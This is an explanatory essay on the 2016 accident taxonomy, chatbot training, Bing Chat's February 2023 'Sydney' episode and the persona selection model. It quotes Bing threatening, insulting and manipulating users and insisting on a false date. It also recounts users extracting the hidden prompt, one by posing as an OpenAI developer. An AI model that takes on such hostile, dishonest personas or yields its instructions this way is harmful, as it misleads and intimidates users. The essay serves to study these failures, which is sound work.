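# Persona Selection Failures and the Causes of Language-Model Accidents: Bing's Sydney and the 2016 Taxonomy

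## The three roots of accidents, and how a chatbot is trained

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies that make chatbots train these models to write as one character, a helpful assistant. Sometimes a model writes as a different character instead. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened and courted users while writing as a character called Sydney. A persona selection failure is an episode in which a model does harm while writing as a character that neither the developer nor the user asked for.

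*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorts machine-learning accidents by three root causes: a wrong objective, an objective that is impractical to evaluate often, and faulty learning. The paper is older than today's chatbots, but it remains a standard reference, and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) calls it the "classic statement" of the modern AI safety problem. It is not obvious where Sydney belongs in this scheme, because that depends on the exact wording of the test for each root and on how a chatbot acquires its behavior.

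### What counts as an accident

Amodei and colleagues use the word "accident" for unintended and harmful behavior that can emerge when the builders of a machine-learning system specify the wrong objective function, take too little care over the learning process, or "commit other machine learning-related implementation errors". An objective function is a formula that scores what the system does. Training adjusts the system to raise that score, or to lower it if it measures error.

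The definition's closing phrase about other errors is a catch-all that none of the paper's five research problems addresses, so the definition is broader than the scheme that follows it. A mistake in the code that connects a trained model to its users could plausibly count as an accident even if it fell under none of the three roots. The definition also omits the case of an objective that is impractical to evaluate often, which appears only later, when the paper sorts accidents by cause.

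The paper also defines an accident more loosely, as a case where "a human designer had in mind" a perhaps informal objective or task, and the system deployed for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It treats deliberate harm separately, listing security (attacks on a machine-learning system) and abuse (attacks using one) as neighboring topics with their own literature.

The taxonomy sorts accidents by "where in the process things went wrong", regardless of how much damage they do or when the damage occurs.

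### The tests

An objective is wrong if maximizing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", because the harm then comes from the objective itself rather than from flaws in training. Amodei and colleagues put two of their five problems in this category, and they illustrate all five with a fictional robot that cleans offices. Negative side effects arise when the objective covers one task and gives no weight to the rest of the environment. For example, the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. Reward hacking arises when the objective has an easy solution that technically satisfies it but defeats its purpose. A robot that earns reward for an office free of messes might disable its own vision so that it never finds any.

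Accidents can happen when the designer knows the right objective, or at least has some way of evaluating it, such as asking a person, but it isn't practical to do so often. The system then extrapolates badly from the few evaluations it gets. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight. Their cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. It could settle doubtful cases by asking people whether they have lost anything, but it can ask only occasionally.

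In practice, designers train on signals that are easier to obtain but "don't perfectly track what we care about", and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* adds that this gap makes side effects and reward hacking worse. This blurs the line between a wrong objective and one that is too hard to evaluate often, since a system trained on a substitute signal is formally maximizing the wrong objective. The case still belongs to the second category because the designer had the right objective available and consulted it too seldom.

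In faulty learning, the objective is correct and the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs, but it causes harm because it has too little training data, poorly curated data, or a model not expressive enough for what it has to learn. One problem under this root is safe exploration, which concerns systems that learn by trying things out. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The other problem is distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training. For example, cleaning strategies learned in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

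The paper treats distribution shift more formally, distinguishing the training distribution $p_0$ from the distribution in use, $p^*$. A robust system should often perform well on $p^*$ and should detect when it is performing badly. Amodei and colleagues emphasize detection because these failures tend to be silent, with the system giving wrong outputs at high confidence. One of their examples is a language model that produces offensive text while confidently rating it as unproblematic, which is as close as the paper comes to a misbehaving chatbot. The damage may come long after training has ended, but the failure still counts as faulty learning because the fault arose during training.

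Each of these tests involves imagining that one problem is fixed and checking whether the harm would remain. If the harm would remain even with perfect learning of the same objective, the objective was at fault; otherwise, the learning was. If the harm would go away once the designer could consult the true objective at every step, the cause was the time or money needed to consult it.

### Pretraining

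A chatbot begins as a predictor of text. Developers gather an enormous number of documents from across the internet, filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material, and train a model to predict how each document continues. For a text made of pieces $x_1, x_2, \dots$ (called tokens, each a word or part of a word), training raises

$$\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next. The formula contains no term for helpfulness or good manners, and no user. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the duration of this phase at weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

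The product is a base model, which is odd to talk to. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations, a deadline under an internet gambling law, the rights of plant breeders, and 2009 being a common year starting on a Thursday. The answer is correct, and the rest is the kind of text that might follow it on a web page.

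Much of the text on the internet is by people or about them, and predicting it well takes some representation of what those people want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing the same job for months. A plausible continuation has to reflect both her hopes and his. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to write as "personas". (Olah is also one of the authors of the 2016 paper.)

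A base model can pass for an assistant if its prompt sets up that role. Marks and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and let the model write the Assistant's next turn. One early version put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the real one. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) note in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that this kind of prompting does not change the model's parameters. The model still predicts text, but the prompt makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

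### Post-training

Developers want something more reliable than a prompt, so they train the model further. Post-training covers everything they do to the parameters after pretraining to turn the text predictor into an assistant. The classic method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They gave a reason that bears on the 2016 scheme. They called the language modeling objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following the user's instructions "helpfully and safely". Two of them, Paul Christiano and John Schulman, had also worked on the 2016 paper.

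The team hired about 40 contractors, who started by writing good answers to prompts. The team then trained GPT-3 to predict those answers, using about 13,000 prompts in all. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same arithmetic as pretraining but on different text. Developers now often use millions of examples, some written by people and some by other models, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers.

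Writing answers is slow work, and comparing them is quicker. For about 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers from best to worst, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The scores are set up so that the probability of a contractor preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

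$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a preference about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the rankings as well as possible. The fit is far from perfect. In a test on separate groups of contractors, reward models predicted the choices of the people they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and the choices of other contractors 69.6 percent of the time. The contractors themselves agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

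Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score from the reward model, and the training algorithm shifts the parameters toward answers that score higher. Ouyang and colleagues ended each such episode after a single answer. The full quantity that they maximized was

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right].$$

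Here $\pi^{\text{RL}}$ is the model in training and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. The $\beta$ term penalizes the model for moving far from that earlier version, which keeps training from raising the score by pushing the model into regions where the reward model is unreliable. The $\gamma$ term brings back the pretraining objective of predicting ordinary documents. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF alone had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

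Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. When criteria conflicted, the team had contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

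Developers have since added to this recipe. Lambert describes post-training today as a process of many stages that uses supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and related methods, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer is correct. Some developers also replace part of the human feedback with judgments from another model that applies a written list of principles.

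### The system prompt and the context

A trained model is only one part of a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access. The system also adds text to the model's input. The developer places instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Many systems add pages fetched from a database or the web as well.

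The context is all the text the model reads when it writes a reply: the system prompt, any retrieved pages and the conversation so far. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, explains in its technical primer that the software supplies the entire conversation history again for every reply. For the tenth reply in a chat, the parameters are the same as they were for the first, but the context also holds the nine earlier exchanges. The developer wrote the system prompt, the user wrote the questions, strangers may have written the retrieved pages, and the model wrote the nine earlier replies.

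### One designer, one objective

In the 2016 scheme, a single designer has a task in mind, writes an objective for it and trains a system on that objective. Amodei and colleagues discussed only reinforcement learning agents and supervised learning systems, but they granted that these were "not the only possible paradigms" and expected similar issues to arise in others.

A chatbot fits this picture loosely. At least two objectives shape its parameters in turn, first predicting the next token and then scoring highly on a reward model. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes training as a sequence of stages, each with its own loss and dataset, and holds that fine-tuning mostly elicits and formats abilities from pretraining instead of teaching new ones. It lists adopting a persona among the things fine-tuning can shape. After training, the system prompt changes the chatbot's behavior again, but without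 any optimization. There may also be more than one designer. Bengio and colleagues note that different developers sometimes carry out different stages, and that one company may build a customer-service chatbot on another company's system.

This matters for the tests because each one involves holding "the objective" fixed and asking what better learning or more frequent checking would do. For a chatbot, the result of perfect learning depends on which objective is meant. Perfect pretraining would produce a model that continues any document exactly as its author might have, whether the author was a nurse or a con man, while perfect RLHF would produce a model that gives whatever answers the reward model scores highest.

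## What Bing Chat did in February 2023, and why

Bing Chat combined a model from OpenAI, hidden instructions from Microsoft and live results from the Bing search engine. Any of these, or the model's training, could have contributed to the trouble that began in the product's first week. The two companies have said least about the training.

### The tests in India

The name Sydney is older than the model that made it famous. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes Microsoft's reply to reporters in February 2023, which called Sydney "an old codename for a chat feature" that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. Bing users in India and China noticed the bot in the first half of 2021, according to the news site Techyes. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing at the time, told the podcast Latent Space in April 2026 that the first version ran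 on Turing-Megatron, a joint model of Microsoft and Nvidia, and used no OpenAI model. Some users thought people must be writing the replies.

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot Sydney had turned rude after being compared with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta spoke of reporting it, the chatbot replied that no one would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed." Willison's blog post *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* (2023) quotes another reply from the thread, "I am perfect and superior", and notes that the chatbot kept returning to a fictional battle between its creator and "Sophia".

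Mollman had no way to confirm that these replies were genuine. But they closely resemble what other users saw three months later, and in November 2022 a hoaxer had no famous Bing transcripts to copy. Microsoft seems to have overlooked the replies. Semafor reported that a support representative answered the thread by asking whether this was a Bing issue. In February 2023 Parakhin tweeted that the tests had drawn "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

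It is uncertain which model wrote to Gupta. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board that the two companies ran jointly. Microsoft's spokesman at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, and the NZ Herald's copy of Roose (2024) has only that denial. The updated article quotes the spokesman as saying that Bing had run "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. (A flight is a trial on some of a product's users.) The safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* dates this confirmation to April 2026, after an investigation by the *New Yorker*, but Microsoft had made it nearly two years earlier. Because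 the flight was small, Gupta could have been talking to the early GPT-4 or to an older model.

### The first ten days

Microsoft opened the new Bing to people on a waiting list on February 7, 2023. Within two days, users had got it to print its hidden instructions. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, first got it to output the name Sydney. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, then posed as an OpenAI developer and asked for "the full Sydney document".

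*Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the leaked prompt text. Almost every line calls the chatbot Sydney, and one line forbids it to disclose that name. Sydney "identifies as 'Bing Search', not an assistant". Its replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging", and its rules are "confidential and permanent". Microsoft confirmed to the press that the document was genuine. Parakhin was more dismissive and wrote that the real prompt would have included sample exchanges. Both statements can be true if the leaked text was only part of the prompt.

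The quarrel over the year took place on February 12, when a Reddit user asked Bing where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing replied that the film was not out yet because it would be released in December 2022. When asked for the date, it correctly gave February 12, 2023. The user pointed out the contradiction, and Bing changed the year to 2022 and insisted on it. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, then called the user "unreasonable and stubborn". Finally, it gave the user the choice of apologizing, dropping the argument or starting a new conversation "with a better attitude". The interface supplied buttons for the first two options.

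In another chat from those days, a user asked Bing to recall their previous conversation. Bing said it could, then produced an empty box. When the user pointed out that the box was empty, Bing wrote that it had lost its memories and did not know what to do. Two messages later it asked, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?"

In *AI #1*, thezvi credits an exchange on February 14 with starting the whole affair. Von Hagen told Bing his name, asked for its honest opinion of him, and asked whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing searched the web for "Marvin von Hagen" and "Bing Chat", found his tweets about the leak, and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It wrote that its rules mattered more, but added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". It also said it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again. Much of the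 rest of the reply closely paraphrases the leaked instructions, including the rule against creative content for influential politicians, so the material for this hostile character came partly from Microsoft's own prompt.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, published his two-hour conversation with Bing Chat on February 16. The chatbot told him that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine, that it was in love with him, and that he was "not happily married". Fortune (2023) reports that he admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone.

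The next day Microsoft limited users to five messages per chat and 50 per day. When a Twitter user described being forced to restart chats after 10 to 15 messages, Parakhin called that fix "not the best way—just the fastest". Bing also began declining to continue when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney. Microsoft soon raised the per-chat limit to six messages and eventually to 30. Roach, a reporter at Digital Trends, linked the gradual increase to refinements in the model.

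### Which behavior came early

Microsoft blamed the trouble on very long chats, a claim that can be roughly checked against the published transcripts. These include several sessions by Ben Thompson, writer of the newsletter Stratechery, who spent about two hours deliberately drawing out the Sydney character.

| Behavior | Where in the chat it appeared |
|---|---|
| Conditional threat to von Hagen | First reply, after two web searches |
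| Distress over missing memories | Third reply |
| Ideas for revenge on von Hagen, at Thompson's request | Sixth reply |
| First open hostility in the *Avatar* quarrel | About the eighth reply |
| "Why are you a bad researcher?", to Thompson | Twelfth reply |
| Other characters, called Venom and Riley | In the course of about two hours |
| Declaration of love to Roose | In a two-hour conversation |

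Willison reprints only highlights of the *Avatar* quarrel, so the count for it is a minimum. The count for the von Hagen case is firmer, because Bing's reply began "Hello, this is Bing", an introduction that the leaked instructions reserve for the start of a conversation.

Threats and distress could therefore appear almost at once. But open hostility toward a user who kept arguing took several turns, and the elaborate alternative characters are known only from long sessions with people who were looking for them. In Thompson's first session, for example, Bing told him it would not seek revenge on von Hagen even if it had no rules. It wrote ideas for revenge only when he told it to pretend the rules did not apply, and the software deleted that answer before he could take a screenshot.

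These transcripts are weak evidence of how often any of this happened, because people posted the strangest replies they got. According to Parakhin, most chats lasted only one to three turns, so there were many short chats in which a rare early failure could appear. The few very long chats still produced some of the most extreme text, which suggests that the risk per chat rose with length. But Roose and Thompson were both pushing the system, so it is hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of what they typed.

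### Long sessions and the user's tone

Some proposed causes of the episode are better supported than others. Some are documented, meaning that a transcript or a named person at one of the companies establishes them. Journalists relying on unnamed sources reported others, and outsiders inferred the rest from the chatbot's behavior.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post published a little over a week after the launch, Microsoft said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies that did not match its "designed tone". Microsoft said this happened because very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. The company added that this took "a lot of prompting", so most people would never see it. On February 21, Jordi Ribas, who led search and AI at Microsoft, repeated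 the point about long sessions.

Microsoft's belief in this explanation is documented, but the explanation itself is an inference, since the post gave no measurements, and it fits only some of the cases. Bing threatened von Hagen, and wrote about losing its memories, before fifteen questions had been asked. The point about tone doesn't fit every case either. The user who asked about memory wrote neutrally throughout. In the *Avatar* quarrel, the user became more conciliatory as Bing became less so, and Bing responded to the remark "i have had a good intention towards you at all times" by accusing the user of deceit.

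Parakhin gave a more specific explanation on Twitter, where he described a "tagging issue" in which the model lost track of who had said what. It would then continue the pattern of the conversation, so arguments tended to go on, and it sometimes predicted the user's next message instead of replying. This fits the *Avatar* chat better than mirroring does, because a program that predicts text is likely to continue a quarrel even if one party has calmed down. The problem could also arise in far fewer than 15 questions. But the tagging issue does not explain the reply to von Hagen, where there was no earlier exchange to continue.

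Any improvement after Microsoft capped chats at five turns wouldn't prove that long chats had caused the trouble. The cap should have removed most of the trouble if they had, but Microsoft also changed the hidden instructions around the same time, telling the chatbot to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user, and it made Bing decline to talk about itself. Any improvement could have come from those changes. It could also have come from users having less room to experiment, since the cap cut off the long sessions in which people like Roose and Thompson had done so.

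### Search results about Sydney

Bing Chat could search the web and find pages about itself. When someone posted an alarming reply from the chatbot, the post could appear in search results within hours, and a later search could copy it into the context of another conversation. The model would then be continuing a text that already described Bing's chatbot as hostile and secretive. Further hostile replies would lead to more news coverage, which later searches could also copy into the model's context.

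Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, described this loop in February 2023. He warned that the same coverage would end up in the training data of later models, which might learn to imitate Sydney from it. By his account, Bing was already retrieving his comments about this by February 16, so it could repeat his theory to anyone who tested it on Bing after that date.

One step of the loop is documented. Bing's reply to von Hagen lists the searches Bing ran and cites what they found. The timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) includes a similar case from the same day, in an Ars Technica headline about Bing Chat losing its mind "when fed Ars Technica article". That article was about the leaked instructions. The larger claim, that coverage of Sydney made Sydney appear more often, is an inference, and nobody has published the counts that would test it.

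Thompson also asked Bing about von Hagen, and Bing again found the tweets about its rules. This time it described von Hagen as "a friendly and intelligent person" and wrote that the tweets did not bother it. Von Hagen had introduced himself and raised the subject of harm, while Thompson asked about a third person. So retrieving the tweets was not enough to produce a threat, at least when the question was mild.

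Thompson also found that after he triggered a search, the next replies were more likely to sound like ordinary Bing than like Sydney. He guessed that the model gave most weight to the latest answer in the chat, and an answer full of search results sounds like a search engine. Retrieved text could evidently push the model toward Sydney or away from it, depending on what the text contained.

The loop also cannot have started the trouble, because Gupta's complaint came before there was any coverage to retrieve. Neither the *Avatar* quarrel nor the memory exchange shows any sign of retrieved articles about Sydney.

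### How much training the model had

Gwern's main theory was that Microsoft had taken an early version of GPT-4, trained it in a hurry on sample dialogues, and used little or no RLHF. He inferred this from the contrast with ChatGPT, which had reached the public ten weeks before Bing Chat and had produced nothing similar. On this theory, the model had supervised fine-tuning, the first step of the InstructGPT recipe, but little of the training that came after it.

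He had several reasons. Bing repeated itself in long, regular patterns, as base models often do and as ChatGPT rarely did. Ten weeks is a short time to build an RLHF system and fit it into a search engine, although he granted that Microsoft had seen the new model in the summer of 2022 and may have had about six months. He also drew on a presentation by Sarah Bird, who led responsible-AI engineering at Microsoft. She described fine-tuning the model with OpenAI, a simulator that held thousands of potentially harmful conversations with Bing, and automatic labeling of the results, but she never mentioned RLHF.

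That last argument is weaker than it looks, because many people in the field use "fine-tuning" for any further training, including RLHF. Willison's similar guess is weaker still. The leaked document was so detailed that he suspected Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead of RLHF, but a product can use both.

If the theory is right, it explains much of Bing's behavior. Training on sample dialogues teaches a model what good replies look like in conversations that resemble the samples. It doesn't penalize bad replies or give the model practice in recovering from them, so a conversation that starts to go wrong may get worse. RLHF penalizes the model's own bad answers directly. The two kinds of training might produce similar behavior in ordinary conversations, and Bing was polite to most people who asked it ordinary questions.

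Microsoft has confirmed only part of Gwern's theory, although he later added a note that it "has now been confirmed". When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft said that the new Bing had been running on an early version of it. OpenAI has said that GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022 and that the company then spent about six months making the model safer. A version that Microsoft adapted in 2022 would have missed some of that work, but this doesn't establish that Microsoft's version had no RLHF.

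Gwern's other support is a *Wall Street Journal* report from June 2023. According to people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move more slowly, warned about releasing a chatbot built on an unreleased GPT-4 without more training, and said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Microsoft launched anyway. Techyes, citing the same report, says Microsoft executives had been anxious about the launch of ChatGPT, which OpenAI told them about a few weeks in advance. Roach concluded that the warnings had "held water". They did describe what happened, but the account rests on unnamed sources, and "more training" could mean RLHF, further fine-tuning or something else.

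There is also evidence against Gwern's theory. Later in 2023 the *New Yorker*, drawing heavily on Microsoft executives, described the company using RLHF on its version of GPT-4, with hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers. Gwern wrote that he did not know how to reconcile this with his theory, and suspected that the work took place after the February launch. The article leaves the timing unclear. On March 1, 2023, Parakhin said that new chat modes in Bing used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Bing was therefore using RLHF three weeks after launch, but it is not known whether it did at launch.

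Bing Chat's use of an early GPT-4 is documented, and a warning that the model needed more training has been reported, but the absence of RLHF is an inference. I find this inference plausible because it explains the contrast with ChatGPT better than long sessions do. If Microsoft mostly skipped RLHF, Sydney is evidence of how a lightly trained model behaves, but little evidence of how well RLHF works. If Microsoft used RLHF fully, Sydney is evidence that a model can still be easily led into a hostile character after RLHF.

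### A personality that was partly deliberate

Parakhin complicated all of these accounts in the 2026 interview, telling Latent Space that Sydney's character was deliberate. He said his team had put a lot of effort into "personality shaping". He had learned its value at the Russian company Yandex, while working on its voice assistant, Alice. The team wanted a chatbot that was polite but "a little bit on edge", since that "draws people in".

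This is a first-hand statement from the person in charge, but it seems to conflict with Microsoft's 2023 post about "a style we didn't intend". Both can be true if the team wanted some edge and got much more than it wanted. Parakhin did not claim that anyone had planned the threats or the declarations of love, and in February 2023 he had called the problem "a genuine surprise". He also did not say whether the shaping was done through the hidden instructions, the sample dialogues or some form of reward. Gwern had speculated that Microsoft reused dialogues from its older chatbots, which could have introduced a ready-made personality, but no one at Microsoft has confirmed this.

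Parakhin also recalled that users of the Turing-Megatron version complained that the chatbot was "gaslighting" them. If he is right, part of the behavior appeared under a different model, before any OpenAI technology was involved, so insufficient training of GPT-4 cannot fully explain it. His recollection is not fully reliable, since in 2023 he had said that the early tests drew no such complaints. Gupta's thread shows that he was wrong about that in at least one case.

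## What counts as a persona selection failure

If Parakhin's memory is right, Bing's chatbot was similarly quarrelsome on two unrelated models. Microsoft's personality shaping may explain both cases. Both models may also have learned the character from their training text, which includes many quarrelsome people and menacing computers. The second explanation fits an account of language models slightly older than Bing Chat, in which a model has no character of its own and writes as whatever character the preceding text makes likely.

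### Simulators and role-play

The best-known early version of this account is *Simulators* (janus, 2022), an essay about base models such as GPT-3. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, wrote it while at the AI company Conjecture and posted it five months before Bing Chat launched. The essay distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained network, from the simulacra, which are the people and things that appear in the text it produces. It compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern a student sitting an exam. If the student fails, that is evidence about the student's knowledge, not about the laws of physics. Likewise, a wrong or vicious reply from GPT-3 is evidence about the character in that text, and a different prompt to the same network may produce an accurate or kind character.

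Gwern had remarked that people who use GPT for long enough start to think of it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. Janus thought this added an agent for no reason. An agent that wanted to predict text well should try to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down. Pretraining encourages none of this, because the network only assigns probabilities to text that already exists, and training never adjusts it according to the consequences of its own writing. Janus also proposed a "prediction orthogonality thesis", that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals, pursued well or badly.

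The argument against a hidden agent applies only to pretraining. In RLHF, unlike in pretraining, the model writes replies, and training adjusts it based on their scores.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) developed the idea three months after the trouble at Bing and used Bing Chat as an example. In its account, the hidden instructions describe a character, and the model continues the dialogue in that role. The conversation adds to the description and can override it, so a user may "deliberately or unwittingly" coax the model into a different role. The new role depends on the tone and subject of the conversation and on the characters in the training text. Fiction has many rejected lovers, like the character Roose encountered, and many AI systems that attack people to protect themselves, like the one von Hagen encountered.

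The comparison with acting is imperfect because an actor usually knows the part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks with it, but a chatbot without hidden notes has nowhere to keep an object, so it gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and the chatbot names an object, regenerating that reply sometimes produces a different object that fits all the answers equally well. Similarly, many characters are compatible with the conversation so far, and each reply rules some out.

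Shanahan and colleagues also argue that a threatening reply shows that the base model can support a nasty character, which is unsurprising given what people write on the internet. They reject the popular idea that it reveals what the model is really like. But they limit their account to base models, and warn that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down after reinforcement learning, which nearly every chatbot the public uses has undergone.

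### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, extended the account to post-trained chatbots with their persona selection model. They claim that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many personas, drawn from real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. They also claim that post-training refines the language model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with this persona. They say the ideas are not original and credit janus and Shanahan, among others.

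A more formal version treats each possible Assistant as a hypothesis. After pretraining, the model has a spread of these hypotheses, including helpful, rude and manipulative Assistants. Each training example then serves as evidence. If training favors reply $y$ to prompt $x$, hypotheses on which the Assistant would say $y$ gain weight and the others lose it. Marks and colleagues use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. Post-training narrows the spread but doesn't reduce it to a single character, so context and chance can still affect which Assistant appears.

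Marks and colleagues also list five limits on their claims. They leave open whether personas explain everything a chatbot does. They accept that post-training can teach things no character in the pretraining text would know, such as the special syntax for operating a software tool. They don't claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context, that the model always stays in character, or that it plays the character well.

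These concessions make the model more believable but also harder to refute. A kind reply fits the Assistant, a cruel reply fits some other persona, and an incoherent reply can be explained as a poor simulation of a persona. Calling Sydney's outbursts a persona selection failure therefore tells us little unless some outbursts would not count as one.

### Characters as a weighted sum

The account has a simple mathematical form:

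$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{personas}} P(\text{persona} \mid \text{context}) \times P(\text{reply} \mid \text{context}, \text{persona}).$$

The probability of a reply is the average of its probability under each character, weighted by how probable that character is given the context. By Bayes' rule, a character gains weight when it predicts the context better than the other characters do.

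Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used a general version of this formula to explain how models learn a task from examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", because the examples point to a hidden concept that links names to nationalities. For a simple kind of artificial training text, they proved that an ideal predictor settles on the right concept as the examples accumulate, if that concept is distinct enough from the alternatives.

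Others have applied the formula to behavior. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) divide a model into a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, whose weights change with the prompt. In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) use the formula to express the persona selection model, with a continuous range of persona states instead of a list. They call the formula's first factor persona selection and its second persona realization.

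An invented example shows how quickly the weights can move. Suppose that only two characters are possible. The Assistant has a weight of 0.99 and insults the user in one reply out of a thousand. A hostile chatbot has a weight of 0.01 and insults the user in three replies out of ten. The probability that the first reply is an insult is

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.3 = 0.00399,$$

or about 0.4 percent. The hostile chatbot contributes 0.003 of this total. If an insult does appear, the hostile chatbot's weight therefore becomes $0.003 / 0.00399$, or about 75 percent. A second insult multiplies the odds in its favor by 300 again.

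| Insults in the context | Weight of the hostile chatbot | Chance that the next reply is an insult |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.4% |
| One | 75% | 23% |
| Two | 99.9% | 30% |

Recovery is much slower. The hostile chatbot is polite in seven replies out of ten, so a polite reply is only weak evidence against it. With these numbers, it takes about 16 polite replies in a row to undo the effect of one insult.

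In this example, the chatbot makes the insults. An insult from the user is mainly evidence about the user. But Parakhin said that Bing's model sometimes lost track of who had said what, and a model with that problem could treat the user's rudeness as the chatbot's. If so, this tagging issue could have changed the chatbot's character as well as confusing the conversation.

The formula alone explains very little about how models work. Wolf and colleagues note that a model's distribution over text can always be written as a mixture by introducing hidden variables, such as the sources of the training data. Zhang and colleagues add that their version doesn't require selection and realization to be separate parts of the network. The account becomes a claim about real models only with the added assumptions that the components are characters whose traits stay consistent from one reply to the next,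 and that the model learned these characters in pretraining.

### Four conditions

An episode is a persona selection failure if it meets four conditions:

1. The model writes as a recognizable character.
2. Neither the developer nor the user asked for that character.
3. The character was available from pretraining.
4. The episode does harm.

For the first condition, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) usefully defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their values have to stay consistent. A single rude sentence is therefore not enough to establish a persona, and neither is a name. Microsoft's instructions called the chatbot Sydney, but most users got a polite Sydney and a few got a vindictive one. By this definition, those are two personas with the same name.

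The second condition is a matter of degree. The edge that Parakhin's team wanted plausibly includes sarcasm and perhaps some sulking, but it doesn't include threatening to report a user to the authorities.

The third condition excludes behavior that only post-training could have taught, such as misusing a tool's special syntax. The whole character need not appear in any one document, because a model can combine traits from many speakers, as it may well have done with Sydney. Some evidence suggests that such traits are available early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) searched 17 pretraining snapshots of OLMo-3 7B, an open base model, for persona vectors, which are directions in the network's internal activity that push its writing toward a trait when researchers add them to that activity. The vectors for the four personas studied emerged early and stayed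 stable through the rest of pretraining.

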